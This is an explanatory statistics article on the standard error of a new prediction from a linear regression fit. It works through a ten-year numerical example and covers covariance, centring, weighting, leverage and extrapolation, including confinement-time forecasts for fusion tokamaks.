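# The standard error of a new prediction from a linear fit

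## The true line, the fitted line and the next observation

Linear regression describes how one quantity changes, on average, as another changes. In its simplest form, it uses a straight line to relate one input, x, to one outcome, y. The line can summarise existing data or predict new observations, such as next year's sales or an instrument's reading at an untried setting. The standard error of a new prediction measures the typical size of the error in such a prediction. It is the standard deviation of the difference between the new observation and the value the line predicts.

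The next observation differs from the forecast for two reasons. The forecaster estimated the line from limited data, so the line is somewhat wrong. Single observations also scatter around the true line, so the forecast would be off even if the fitted line were perfect.

### The model

The usual starting point is the equation

y = a + bx + noise

Here a is the intercept (the line's height at x = 0) and b is the slope (its rise for each unit of x). The true line, a + bx, gives the average outcome at each input. The noise is whatever pushes a particular outcome above or below that average. ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, defines a regression model using the same two parts, a function for the mean outcome at each input and a distribution for the scatter around it.

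The noise variance, σ², measures the size of the scatter. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the outcome.

Penn State's *Simple Linear Regression* illustrates the true line with school grades and college entrance tests. The line joins the mean test scores of all students with grade averages of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and individual students land above and below it. Zuev (2016), in *Statistical Inference*, does something similar with real measurements, the heights of 1,375 British mothers and their adult daughters that Karl Pearson collected in the 1890s. Zuev divided the data into eight slices by the mother's height and averaged the daughters' heights in each slice. The eight averages fell almost perfectly on a straight line, but daughters of equally tall mothers still differed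 in height, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 inches.

The average is harder to define when the data are yearly, because there is only one year 7. The true line's value at year 7 has to mean the average over all the outcomes that year could have produced, which nobody can observe. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the true values of a and b as unknowable outside simulation experiments.

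The true line is fixed but unknown. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Method of Least Squares for Simple Linear Regression* (2015) describes its height at a given input as "some number or other, and we just happen not to know it." The fitted line is an estimate of the true line from noisy data, so different noise would have produced a different fitted line.

### What the model assumes

We make three assumptions, which we drop in a later section. First, the true relationship is a straight line. Second, the noise is independent from one observation to the next, so a high outcome in year 4 doesn't help predict the noise in year 5. Third, the noise averages zero and has the same variance σ² at every input, which is why the fit gives every data point equal weight.

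Penn State adds the condition that the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). Carnegie Mellon University derives the fitted line and its standard errors without this condition, but a forecaster uses it to turn a standard error into a range with a stated chance of being right. NIST also requires that the inputs contain no measurement error, which is not a problem when the inputs are calendar years.

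With yearly data, independence is probably the assumption to worry about most, because whatever raises the outcome in one year often persists into the next.

### Fitting a line to ten years

Suppose a forecaster has ten yearly observations, with x running from 1 to 10:

13, 13, 17, 17, 20, 22, 23, 27, 27, 31

Many lines pass near these points. The method of least squares gives a rule for choosing one. For any candidate line, take each observed outcome and subtract the line's value at that input. The difference is the residual. Square the residuals and add them up. The fitted line is the line with the smallest total. (Without the squaring, positive and negative residuals would cancel, and a terrible line could score zero.)

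Calculus turns this rule into two formulas, and the arithmetic for the ten years is short.

1. The average input is 5.5 and the average outcome is 21.
2. For each year, take the distance of x from 5.5 and square it. These squares add up to 82.5.
3. For each year, multiply the distance of x from 5.5 by the distance of y from 21. Year 1 gives (−4.5) × (−8) = 36, year 2 gives (−3.5) × (−8) = 28, and so on. The ten products add up to 165.
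4. The slope is 165 / 82.5 = 2.
5. The intercept is 21 − 2 × 5.5 = 10.

The fitted line is exactly 10 + 2x. On average, the outcome starts near 12 in year 1 and rises by 2 a year.

| Year x | Outcome y | Fitted line | Residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 17 | 18 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
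| 7 | 23 | 24 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | 27 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 28 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | 31 | 30 | 1 | 1 |

The squared residuals sum to 8. Could some other line do better? Trying out rivals one at a time will never settle this, but a little algebra does. Any line has some height h at x = 5.5 and some slope b, and its sum of squared residuals on these data works out to

8 + 10(h − 21)² + 82.5(b − 2)²

The second and third terms cannot be negative, and both are zero only when h = 21 and b = 2, which gives the fitted line. Any other line has a total above 8. For example, the line 11 + 2x has height 22 at x = 5.5, so its total is 8 + 10 = 18, even though it passes exactly through four of the ten points and the fitted line passes through only two.

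This calculation doesn't use the model's assumptions, so even data that follow a curve have a least-squares line. Zuev reproduces a well-known demonstration by the statistician Frank Anscombe, who made up four data sets that share one fitted line, although the points of one set plainly bend. The assumptions determine whether the line estimates anything worth knowing.

### Residuals, noise and the divisor n − 2

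The noise is an observation's distance from the true line, while the residual is the observation's distance from the fitted line.

Suppose the true line is 9 + 2.1x. Its value at year 1 is then 11.1. The observation was 13, so the noise was 1.9, while the residual in the table is only 1. Over all ten years, the squared noise adds up to 10.85, compared with 8 for the squared residuals.

The shortfall arises because least squares chooses the line with the smallest possible sum of squared residuals for these data. The sum of squares around the true line can't be smaller, so a forecaster who averaged the ten squared residuals would tend to underestimate σ².

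The correction is to divide by n − 2 instead of n, where n is the number of data points. Why 2? The formula for the sum of squares gives the answer. Put the true line into it, and it becomes:

squared noise = squared residuals + 10(error in height)² + 82.5(error in slope)²

where the height is the one at x = 5.5. On the left are ten noise terms, so the average total over many repetitions is 10σ². On the right, the fitted height has variance σ²/10 and the fitted slope has variance σ²/82.5, as Carnegie Mellon University derives. Multiply by 10 and by 82.5, and each of the last two terms averages exactly σ². That leaves 8σ² for the squared residuals. Dividing their sum by 8 gives an estimate that is right on average.

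Statisticians usually describe this in terms of degrees of freedom. ASTM (2023) counts them as the number of independent data points minus the number of parameters that must be estimated from the data before the variance can be calculated. A straight line has two parameters, so only eight of the ten residuals in the table are free to vary. Least-squares residuals always sum to zero, and they still do after each is multiplied by its x. Given the first eight residuals, these two conditions determine that the last two are −1 and 1.

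For the ten years, the estimate of the noise variance is 8/8 = 1. Its square root is the residual standard deviation, s = 1, so single observations typically fall about one unit from the line. Dividing by 10 instead of 8 would have given s = 0.89. Carnegie Mellon University warns that textbooks and software differ on which divisor belongs in the "mean squared error", so it is worth checking before using someone else's figure.

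The data above were constructed to give round numbers. A more typical example is Penn State's fit of weight on height for ten students, where the squared residuals sum to 597.4 and s is 8.64 pounds. In both cases s is an estimate of σ, and ten observations do not give a very precise one.

### What a standard error is

ASTM (2017) defines a standard error as the standard deviation of a sample statistic in repeated sampling, or an estimate of it. A statistic is any number calculated from data, such as a mean, a slope, or the height of a fitted line at year 15.

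"Repeated sampling" means imagining the same ten years happening thousands of times, with the same true line but new noise each time. Each time, the forecaster gets ten new outcomes, fits a new line and reads off its value at year 15. These values would scatter around the true line's height at year 15, and their standard deviation is the standard error of the fitted line there.

A simulation from Carnegie Mellon University generates ten data points around a known true line, 5 − 2x, fits a line to them, and repeats the process twenty times. The twenty fitted lines scatter around the true one and spread further apart away from the centre of the data.

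Each real year happens only once, so we can't carry out the reruns. Under the assumptions, we can instead calculate the standard error with a formula that uses only the data at hand, with s in place of the unknown σ. Because s is an estimate, the standard error is also an estimate, with its own error.

More data shrinks the standard error of the fitted line but leaves the residual standard deviation, s, roughly unchanged, because s estimates the scatter of single outcomes around the line, and collecting more outcomes doesn't reduce that scatter. Pearson's 1,375 pairs determine the line for heights quite closely, but the next daughter's height can still easily be two inches off it.

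The prediction standard error extends the idea to an outcome that has not happened yet. Each imagined rerun produces a new fitted line and a new observation at year 15. The prediction standard error is the standard deviation, across reruns, of the gap between the line at year 15 and that observation.

### Two questions about year 15

The forecaster now wants to know where the true line is in year 15 and where that year's observation will fall.

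The fitted line gives 10 + 2 × 15 = 40, the best guess for both the true line and the observation in year 15. The noise averages zero, and the noise in the first ten years carries no information about the noise in year 15, so there is no reason to shift the forecast of the observation up or down from the line. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* gives aParallel example with skin cancer deaths in the United States, comparing the average death rate across all places at 40 degrees north with the rate in one such place, Chambersburg, Pennsylvania. The fitted line gives 150 deaths per 10 million people for both. NIST calls the first task estimation and the second prediction.

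Year 15 is five years beyond the last observation, so either answer depends on the true line staying straight where there are no data to check it. Zuev lists such careless extrapolation among the common misuses of regression. We assume for now that the line does stay straight.

The best guess for year 15 is the same whether we are estimating the height of the true line or predicting that year's observation. The standard error for the true line is 1.09, which covers only the error of the fitted line. The standard error for the observation is 1.48 because it also includes the noise of the new observation.

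The pretend true line, 9 + 2.1x, is 40.5 at year 15, so the fitted line's forecast of 40.0 is 0.5 too low. If the noise that year is −1.2, the observation is 39.3, which is 0.7 below the forecast. The forecaster sees only the 0.7 difference and can't tell that it combines an error of 0.5 in the fitted line with noise of 1.2 in the opposite direction.

At year 15, both standard errors are larger than the residual standard deviation, s = 1. A forecaster who used s as the uncertainty would be overconfident about the observation and slightly overconfident even about the line.

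## The standard error of the fitted line

The fitted line's height at year 15 is a + 15b, so any error in it comes from the fitted intercept a, the fitted slope b, or both. For the ten years of data, the standard errors are 0.68 for the intercept and 0.11 for the slope. The errors in a and b are correlated, and taking this into account gives a standard error of 1.09 for the height. Ignoring the correlation would give 1.79.

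### Adding up the errors in a and b

Write x0 for the input at which we want the line's height. In each imagined rerun of the ten years, the fitted line's error at x0 is

error in a + x0 × (error in b)

Square this and average over many reruns, and the result is

Var(line at x0) = Var(a) + x0² Var(b) + 2 x0 Cov(a, b)

Cov(a, b), the covariance of a and b, is the average product of their errors. It is negative when an intercept that is too low tends to come with a slope that is too steep, and zero when the errors have no such tendency.

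Let x̄ be the mean input and Sxx the sum of squared distances from it, which is 82.5 for the ten years. Least squares then gives

Var(a) = σ²(1/n + x̄²/Sxx)

Var(b) = σ²/Sxx

Cov(a, b) = −σ² x̄/Sxx

The minus sign arises because the fitted line always passes through the middle of the data, which here is the point with x = 5.5 and y = 21. Making the line steeper about that point lowers its height at x = 0.

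With s = 1 standing in for σ, the parameter covariance for the ten years is:

| | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.467 | −0.067 |
| Slope | −0.067 | 0.012 |

At year 15, the intercept contributes 0.467, the slope contributes 15²/82.5 = 2.727, and the covariance term contributes 2 × 15 × (−5.5/82.5) = −2.000. The total is 1.194, and its square root is 1.09. Morrison's (2014) handout for Excel users, *Obtaining Uncertainty Measures on Slope and Intercept of a Least Squares Fit*, derives the general formula the same way.

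### Centring the inputs

The algebra is easier if we describe the line by its height at the mean input, 5.5, instead of its height at x = 0, where there are no data. The line 10 + 2x can then be written as 21 + 2(x − 5.5). Statisticians call this centring.

The line's height at the mean input is the average outcome, so its variance is σ²/n. The slope still has variance σ²/Sxx, but its error now has zero covariance with the error in the height.

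Suppose noise pushes the year 10 outcome up by 1. The average outcome rises by 0.1 and the slope rises by 4.5/82.5, or about 0.055. If the same push comes in year 1, the average still rises by 0.1, but the slope falls by 0.055. Over all ten years the effects on the slope cancel, because the distances from the mean input sum to zero, so a line that is too high in the middle is no more likely to be too steep than too shallow.

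The two variances therefore simply add:

Var(line at x0) = σ²[1/n + (x0 − x̄)²/Sxx]

At year 15 this is 1/10 + 9.5²/82.5 = 0.100 + 1.094 = 1.194, as before.

The two formulas agree at every input. Expanding (x0 − x̄)² gives x0² − 2x0x̄ + x̄². The x̄² term combines with 1/n to give Var(a), the x0² term gives the slope's contribution, and the middle term gives the covariance contribution.

The centred version is also easier to picture. Carnegie Mellon University explains the first term as noise in the height of the data's centre, which the line has to pass through. This error shifts the whole line up or down. The second term comes from error in the slope, which makes the line pivot about the centre, so it has no effect at x = 5.5 and a larger effect further away.

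| Input x0 | Shift term | Pivot term | Standard error of the line | Result without the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.100 | 1.336 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 5.5 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.59 | 1.30 |
| 15 | 0.100 | 1.094 | 1.09 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 2.548 | 1.63 | 2.31 |

By year 15, uncertainty in the slope accounts for nearly all of the fitted line's standard error. Knowing the line's height at x = 5.5 exactly would only reduce the standard error from 1.09 to 1.05, so extra observations near the middle of the data would barely help.

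Spreading the inputs out helps a lot more. Suppose the forecaster could choose the inputs, and took five observations at x = 1 and five at x = 10. Sxx would rise to 202.5, and the standard error at x = 15 would fall to 0.74 with no more data than before. (The catch is that data at only two inputs can never reveal a curve.)

We can also ask how much each year matters to the forecast. The line's height at x0 is a weighted sum of the outcomes, in which the outcome at input x has the weight

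1/n + (x0 − x̄)(x − x̄)/Sxx

In the forecast for year 15, the year 10 outcome has a weight of 0.62 and the year 1 outcome has a weight of −0.42, so the forecast would have been 0.42 lower if the year 1 outcome had been 14 instead of 13. The squares of the ten weights again add up to 1.194.

These weights are not based on how close an observation is to the input we are predicting at. Carnegie Mellon University's *Linear Regression as Prediction* (2022) calls this "stupid, but also required to get a straight line." It makes sense if the true relationship is straight, since year 1 is then as informative about the slope as year 10, but the standard error of the line does not account for curvature beyond the data.

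### Measuring distance in standard deviations

Whether 9.5 years is a long way from the mean depends on how widely the inputs vary. Hammett, in *Notes on uncertainties in extrapolating a multiple regression*, a draft from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, therefore writes the variance as

(σ²/n)(1 + λ²)

where λ is the distance from the mean input, divided by the standard deviation of the inputs. (This standard deviation uses the divisor n, not n − 1.) For the ten years it is √8.25 = 2.87, so year 15 has λ = 9.5/2.87 = 3.3.

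At λ = 0 the standard error is σ/√n, the same as for an average. The variance is twice as large at λ = 1 as at λ = 0, and almost twelve times as large at λ = 3.3, which more than cancels the tenfold reduction in variance from having ten observations. A single observation in year 15 would estimate the true line there with a standard error of 1, which is smaller than the 1.09 from the ten earlier years.

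The standard error of the line exceeds σ when λ² is greater than n − 1. With ten observations, this happens beyond three standard deviations, or just past year 14. With 1,000 observations, it takes more than thirty standard deviations, provided the straight line still holds that far out.

### Dropping the covariance

Software makes it easy to forget the covariance. Morrison lists the ten statistics that Excel's LINEST function returns for a straight-line fit, which include the standard errors of the slope and the intercept but not their covariance. A forecaster who combines only the two standard errors gets √(0.467 + 2.727) = 1.79 at year 15.

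Leaving out the covariance term can also make the standard error too small, so the mistake is not always on the safe side. At x0 = −5 the term is positive, and leaving it out gives 0.88 instead of the correct 1.20.

The size of the mistake also depends on where we put zero. Suppose the forecaster numbers the ten years 2017 to 2026, so that year 15 becomes 2031. The forecast is still 40 and its correct standard error is still 1.09, but the calculation without the covariance now gives 315. The intercept is now the line's height in year 0, about two thousand years before the data begin, so its standard error is very large.

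With calendar years, the full formula adds two terms of nearly 50,000 each and subtracts one of nearly 100,000, leaving 1.194. Rounding the inputs to this sum to four figures gives a meaningless result. Centring the years avoids the problem.

Separate confidence intervals for a and b don't solve the problem either, because they don't show which intercepts go with which slopes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) notes that the line's height depends on both parameters, so a forecaster would need a joint region for the pair.

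For an ordinary straight-line fit, the missing covariance is minus the mean input times the squared standard error of the slope. For the ten years, that is −5.5 × 0.0121 = −0.067.

Hammett tried to check the extrapolation formula against an early edition of P. R. Bevington's data-analysis textbook and found that it also omitted the covariance for a straight line. Bevington's separate formulas for the two variances give the right answer only after centring, which makes the covariance zero.

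### When some observations are better than others

So far every observation has counted equally, which suits data with equal noise. But the noise can change, for example when an instrument improves over the years or a survey grows. If the forecaster knows each observation's noise variance, the natural weight w is 1 divided by that variance. Weighted least squares multiplies each squared residual by its weight and chooses the line with the smallest total.

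Centring still works, as long as we centre on the weighted mean of the inputs:

x̄w = Σwx / Σw

Here Σ means "add up over all the observations". The fitted line passes through the weighted mean point, and that is now the place where it is most certain. The variance becomes

Var(line at x0) = 1/Σw + (x0 − x̄w)²/Σw(x − x̄w)²

The two terms again correspond to a shift and a pivot of the line. The formula has no separate σ² because the weights already contain the noise variances. If every observation has the same variance σ², every weight is 1/σ² and it reduces to the earlier formula.

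The covariance between shift and pivot is still zero. An observation's weight w multiplies its influence on both the height and the slope, and its noise variance is 1/w, so one factor of w cancels. The covariance is therefore proportional to Σw(x − x̄w), which is zero by the definition of the weighted mean.

Suppose the noise variance σ² is known to be 1 for the first five years and is 1/4 for the last five observations. The weights are then 1 and 4.

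1. The weights add up to 5 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 25.
2. The weighted mean of the inputs is (15 + 4 × 40)/25 = 7, compared with 5.5 before.
3. The weighted squared distances from 7 add up to 90 + 4 × 15 = 150.
4. At year 15, the variance is 1/25 + 8²/150 = 0.040 + 0.427 = 0.467.

The standard error is 0.68. The weighted line is 9.72 + 2.04x, so the forecast for year 15 changes only from 40 to 40.32.

The improvement comes partly from having more precise data and partly from having the precise observations closer to year 15. If the first five observations were the precise ones, the weighted mean year would be 4 and the standard error at year 15 would be 0.92. Weighting contributes less than one might expect. An ordinary unweighted line fitted to the same improved data would have a true standard error of 0.73 at year 15.

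### Known error bars and relative weights

The figure of 0.68 depends on the forecaster knowing the noise variances. A laboratory may know them from repeated calibration, but often a forecaster knows only that some observations are more precise than others. For example, if the later surveys had four times as many respondents as the earlier ones, their variance should be a quarter as large, but the forecaster may not know the actual value of either variance.

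In that case the weights are right only up to a common scale. Multiplying them all by ten would leave the fitted line unchanged, but the formula above would give a variance ten times smaller. The forecaster has to estimate the scale by dividing the sum of the weighted squared residuals by n − 2, and then multiply the variance of the line by that estimate.

For the ten years, the choice changes the standard error at year 15 from 0.68 to 1.07. The weighted squared residuals around the weighted line add up to 19.76. Dividing by 8 gives 2.47, and multiplying the variance by this factor raises it from 0.467 to 1.153.

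I would not want to defend the figure of 0.68 with these data. If the error bars were correct, the weighted squared residuals would add up to about 8 on average. Here they add up to 19.76, and with normal noise a total that high would turn up only about once in ninety tries. The problem is visible in the original table, where the last five outcomes scatter around the line as widely as the first five, which is odd if their noise is really half as large.

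Fitting programs differ in which version they report. Doubling every error bar and rerunning the fit shows which one a program uses. The standard errors double if the program treats the error bars as known, and stay the same if it treats the weights as relative.

### Several inputs

Most forecasts use more than one input. Hammett handles this by writing the prediction as a sum of coefficients times inputs, with a constant input of 1 for the intercept. The variance then has the form

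Var(fitted value at x0) = x0ᵀ C x0

Here x0 is the list of inputs for the new case, starting with the 1, and C is the parameter covariance, now a larger table. The expression multiplies the covariance of every pair of coefficients by the two matching inputs and adds up the results. For the straight line at year 15, x0 is (1, 15), and the four products are 0.467, 2.727, −1.000 and −1.000, as in the first calculation of this section.

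With equal noise, C = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of inputs with one row per observation. For a weighted fit with known variances, C = (XᵀWX)⁻¹, where W has the weights along its diagonal. A fit with eight inputs and an intercept has nine variances and 36 distinct covariances, so a published list of coefficients and standard errors omits 36 numbers that a reader needs to calculate the uncertainty of a prediction.

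The standard error of the fit is still smallest at the mean of all the inputs. University of Michigan's *STATS 413* shows that it equals σ/√n there, however many inputs there are.

### Leverage

Statisticians have a name for the quantity that multiplies σ² when x0 is one of the data points. They call it the point's leverage. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) defines it as the rate at which the fitted value at a point changes when the outcome there changes. For a straight line, it is

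1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx

Year 10 has a leverage of 0.345. If its outcome had been one unit higher, the fitted line there would have been 0.345 higher. Year 5 has a leverage of 0.103. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, which is two here, so the average for the ten years is 2/10 = 0.2.

A data point's leverage cannot exceed 1. The same expression equals 1.194 at year 15, which is a sign that the forecast is outside the range of the data.

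Leverage depends only on the inputs, so according to Carnegie Mellon University it would be the same whatever outcome was being predicted. A forecaster can therefore compare possible sets of inputs before collecting any outcomes. For example, adding one observation at year 15 to the existing ten would cut the standard error of the line there from 1.09 to 0.74.

### Inside every range but far from the data

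With one input, it is easy to see when a forecast is an extrapolation. With two, it is surprisingly easy to miss.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst fits sales to floor area and staff numbers for ten shops, and the noise has σ = 1. The floor areas, in some convenient unit, are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The staff numbers, in the same order, are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10 and 9. Two new shops both have a floor area of 9, but one has a staff of 9 and the other has a staff of 2.

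Each of these values is well within the range of the data, but the standard error of the fitted value is 0.50 for the first shop and 2.24 for the second. The second shop's standard error is twice that of the straight line at year 15.

The reason is that large shops in the data always have many staff. The ten shops give good evidence about what happens when area and staff rise together, but hardly any about what happens when one rises and the other falls. Area and staff never differ by more than 1 in the data, but they differ by 7 in the second new shop.

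Hammett's formula still works if λ is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation between the inputs into account. As Carnegie Mellon University explains, this distance counts a step in a direction where the data vary little as longer than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot. Both new shops are 1.2 standard deviations from the mean on each input, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.2 and the second has one of 7. With λ = 7, the formula gives a variance of (1 + 49)/10 = 5, whose square root is 2.24.

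Checking each input's range would therefore falsely reassure the analyst, who has to calculate the distance instead. According to University of Washington lecture notes, histograms can't show leverage, and even scatterplots of two inputs at a time may not show it.

### Extrapolating to a fusion reactor

Fusion researchers face this problem when they design a new tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. They need to predict its energy confinement time, which measures how well the plasma keeps its heat. No widely accepted theory predicts this time from first principles for a reactor, so designers fit data from existing tokamaks and extrapolate to larger or more powerful ones.

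The usual fit is a power law, a product of inputs such as the plasma current, heating power and machine size, each raised to a fitted exponent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives a linear fit with several inputs. Hammett had this use in mind. The new point might be ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, or an existing machine that the analyst leaves out of the fit as a test.

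In *Uncertainties in the confinement time prediction for ITER*, Kardaun describes the standard calculation. It multiplies the distance from ITER's planned operating point to the centre of gravity of the database by the residual standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. Kardaun replaces the actual number of observations with a smaller "effective" number, because the database contains several snapshots with correlated errors from the same experimental run, and because the inputs contain measurement error.

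This adjustment can matter more than anything else in the formula. *Next Step Tokamak Physics*, by Kardaun, Kallenbach and colleagues, reports a fit to 2,593 observations with a typical residual of 15.3%. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor lies ten standard deviations from the centre of the data. If all the observations were independent, the standard error of the fitted value would be about 3%. If they carried only as much information as 100 independent observations, it would be about 15%.

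A deeper difficulty is that the thousands of observations come from a small number of machines. Kardaun credits K. Riedel with a thought experiment in which physicists build 1,000 ITERs and run each at the same settings. The machines' confinement times would differ, because how a new machine performs is partly a matter of chance. The scatter between existing machines is the evidence about this variation, and more observations from the same machines add little to it.

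Kardaun describes several other meanings a 95% interval for ITER might have. One uses the range of curved fits that also match the data well. Another comes from the physicist T. Takizuka, who said that the confinement time must lie within the interval, "otherwise I lose my job." A 1995 workshop combined statistics with expert discussion to arrive at a standard deviation of 20 to 25% and an interval of roughly 3.5 to 9 seconds around a prediction of 6 seconds. For a later ITER design, Kardaun and colleagues predicted about 3.5 seconds, give or take 20%, with an allowance for curvature in the logarithms.

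These ranges are much wider than the 3% in the illustration, and I think they should be, because the regression formula covers only the errors in the coefficients of one assumed power law.

In *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*, Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026) studied how many inputs such a power law should have. They ordered the tokamaks by starting date and used the earlier machines to predict each next one. Adding inputs always improved the fit to the existing data, but the typical error in predicting the next machine was smallest with three inputs and grew as they added more.

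The shop example shows why this can happen. An analyst who uses floor area without staff numbers gets a standard error of 0.50 for both new shops. For a given noise variance, adding an input can never reduce the standard error of the fitted value, and can greatly increase it for an unusual combination of inputs. But leaving out an input that matters causes a systematic error. Butt and colleagues found that their measure of systematic error was smallest with five inputs, so the best number of inputs depends partly on which kind of error concerns the forecaster more.

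The choice of fit changes the predicted confinement time for SPARC, a compact tokamak now under construction. The long-standing power law predicts 0.77 seconds, the three-input fit by Butt and colleagues predicts 0.68, and their four-input fit predicts 0.58. The standard error of each fit is calculated as if its list of inputs were correct, so it includes none of the differences between these predictions.

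## Why a new observation adds a term that the line does not have

At year 15 the prediction standard error is 1.48, compared with 1.09 for the line, because it includes year 15's own noise.

### The derivation

The forecast is the fitted line's height at x0. The outcome is the true line's height there plus the new noise. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast gives

forecast error = (fitted line − true line) − new noise

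The difference in brackets is the line's error.

Squaring the forecast error in each imagined rerun and averaging gives

Var(forecast error) = Var(line at x0) + σ² − 2 Cov(line's error, new noise)

The covariance is zero if the forecaster fitted the line without the new observation and the new noise is independent of the old noise. The line's error at year 15 is then a weighted sum of only the ten old noises, so its product with the new noise averages zero and the last term disappears.

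The argument also needs the new observation to follow the same true line as the old ones, with the same noise variance. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, calls this a stable relationship. Putting in the line's variance then gives

Var(forecast error) = σ²[1 + 1/n + (x0 − x̄)²/Sxx]

The 1 in the brackets is the term for the new observation. At year 15 the three terms are 1, 0.100 and 1.094. Their sum is 2.194, and the square root of that is 1.48.

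The variances add even though the error formula has a minus sign, because subtracting noise that averages zero spreads the result as much as adding it does. The standard errors don't add. Their sum, 1.09 + 1 = 2.09, would be right only if the two errors always moved the forecast error in the same direction, but in about half of the reruns they partly cancel.

The formula for the line has no 1 because the true line's height at year 15, though unknown to the forecaster, is the same in every rerun. Only the fitted line varies in "fitted line − true line". Brunner (2020), in *Prediction Intervals*, proves the result for any number of inputs and also treats the line's height as an unknown constant and the new observation as a random variable.

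Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains the term by first assuming that the true line is known. Suppose the average skin cancer death rate at 40 degrees north is exactly 150 per 10 million, and rates at individual places vary around it with a standard deviation of 20. About 95% of places at that latitude then have rates between 110 and 190, a range 80 wide even with no uncertainty about the line. The actual fit gives a range of 111 to 189, which is slightly narrower because the scatter in the data is a little under 20, and knowing the true line would hardly narrow it.

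### When a premise fails

If the new noise is correlated with the old noise, the covariance term is no longer zero. Suppose σ = 1 and the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years, which halves with each additional year of separation. For a forecast of year 11, the fitted line and the new observation then tend to fall on the same side of the true line, and the true prediction standard error is 1.13, compared with 1.21 from the formula. By year 15 this effect has almost disappeared, but correlated noise also tilts the fitted line more than independent noise would, so the true standard error is 1.81, compared with 1.48 from the formula.

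Correlation also changes the best forecast, which is on the line when the noise is independent. If high years tend to follow high years and year 10 was high, the forecast for year 11 should be somewhat above the line.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows x0, which is easy to overlook when x0 is a calendar year. If the input is next year's oil price, the forecaster has to predict that too. With a slope of 2, an input that is typically off by half a unit adds an error of about 1, as large as the noise in the ten-year example. Estima's *Forecast Performance*, a page from a software manual, restricts the simple formula to static forecasts for a related reason. In a dynamic forecast, the forecast for one period becomes an input for the next, and the errors accumulate.

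Henry Schultz, who estimated demand curves at the University of Chicago, published "The Standard Error of a Forecast From a Curve" in 1930. Fox's encyclopedia entry *Schultz, Henry* describes it as a major article that derived standard errors of forecast for curves of various types. Fox does not say whether these included the scatter of the new observation, and the title would fit either case. Checking the formula for the 1 shows whether a "standard error of forecast" in older work includes this scatter.

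By 1938 Schultz had serious reservations about using such standard errors on time series at all. According to Biddle's *Statistical Inference in Economics, 1920–1965* (2017), Schultz complained that successive observations are not independent, since they depend on each other in changing ways, and that the relationship is not stable, since the "universe" the observations come from does not "stay put."

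Warren Persons, president of the American Statistical Association in 1923, had made a similar objection. The theory treats the next period as one more random draw from the same population, but a forecaster usually knows some ways the next period will differ. If a factory is about to close, the scatter of the last ten years is a poor guide to next year's.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo answered part of this in 1944 by treating a time series as the output of a mechanism that could have produced endless other series. The imagined reruns of the ten years use the same idea. According to Biddle, Haavelmo's proposal did not address the worry that the mechanism itself might change. That seems right, because rerunning the past gives no evidence about whether year 15 will resemble it.

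### How the line's error compares with the noise

The new-observation term is the same at every input, while the line's error grows with distance from the mean input. For the ten years of data, with s = 1:

| Input x0 | Standard error of the line | Prediction standard error | Noise as a share of the squared prediction standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 74% |
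| 14.1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 15 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 46% |
| 20 | 1.63 | 1.91 | 27% |
| 30 | 2.72 | 2.89 | 12% |

The line's error exceeds the noise beyond about x = 14.1, where (x0 − 5.5)²/82.5 reaches 0.9. Leaving out the new-observation term therefore matters most in the middle of the data, where it makes the standard error less than a third of what it should be. At year 30, it makes the standard error only 6% too small. Using s alone leaves out the line's error instead, which makes the standard error 5% too small at x = 5.5 and 65% too small at year 30.

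More data reduces the standard error of the line but not the noise in the new observation, so the prediction standard error cannot fall below the standard deviation of that noise, which is 1 here. If the series had run for forty years with the same noise, the standard error of the line five years past its end would be 0.37 instead of 1.09, but the prediction standard error would fall only from 1.48 to 1.07.

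### Galton's children

Ding uses heights that Francis Galton collected from British families in the nineteenth century to illustrate the contrast. The fit predicts a child's height from a combined height for the two parents. The predict function in R, a statistics program, gives a 95% range for either the average child or a single new child.

For the shortest parents that Ding lists, the predicted height of a child is 60.88 inches. The range is 59.74 to 62.01 inches for the average child and 54.13 to 67.63 inches for one new child. With hundreds of children in the data, these ranges extend about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the standard error is 0.58 inches for the line and 3.44 inches for a new child. The noise accounts for 97% of the squared prediction standard error, even though these parents are unusually short.

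Moving five steps down Ding's list, towards more typical parents, reduces the width of the range for the average child by about a quarter, from 2.27 to 1.68 inches. The width for a single child barely changes, from 13.50 to 13.42 inches.

The scatter around Galton's line is about 3.4 inches, much more than the 2.3 inches among daughters of equally tall mothers in Pearson's data. Most of the difference is probably because Galton's children include both sons and daughters. When the parents' height is the only input, the difference between the sexes becomes part of the noise. Measuring more families would not reduce this noise, but adding the child's sex as an input would. So σ is irreducible only as long as the model's inputs stay the same.

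### The average of several new observations

Sometimes the forecast is for an average, such as mean sales over three years or the mean reading of several instruments. The average of m new observations at the same input contains the average of m new noises, whose variance is σ²/m if they are independent. The variance of the forecast error becomes

σ²[1/m + 1/n + (x0 − x̄)²/Sxx]

With m = 1, this is the formula for one new observation. As m grows, the first term goes to zero and the formula becomes the one for the line, because the average of m new observations approaches the true line's height.

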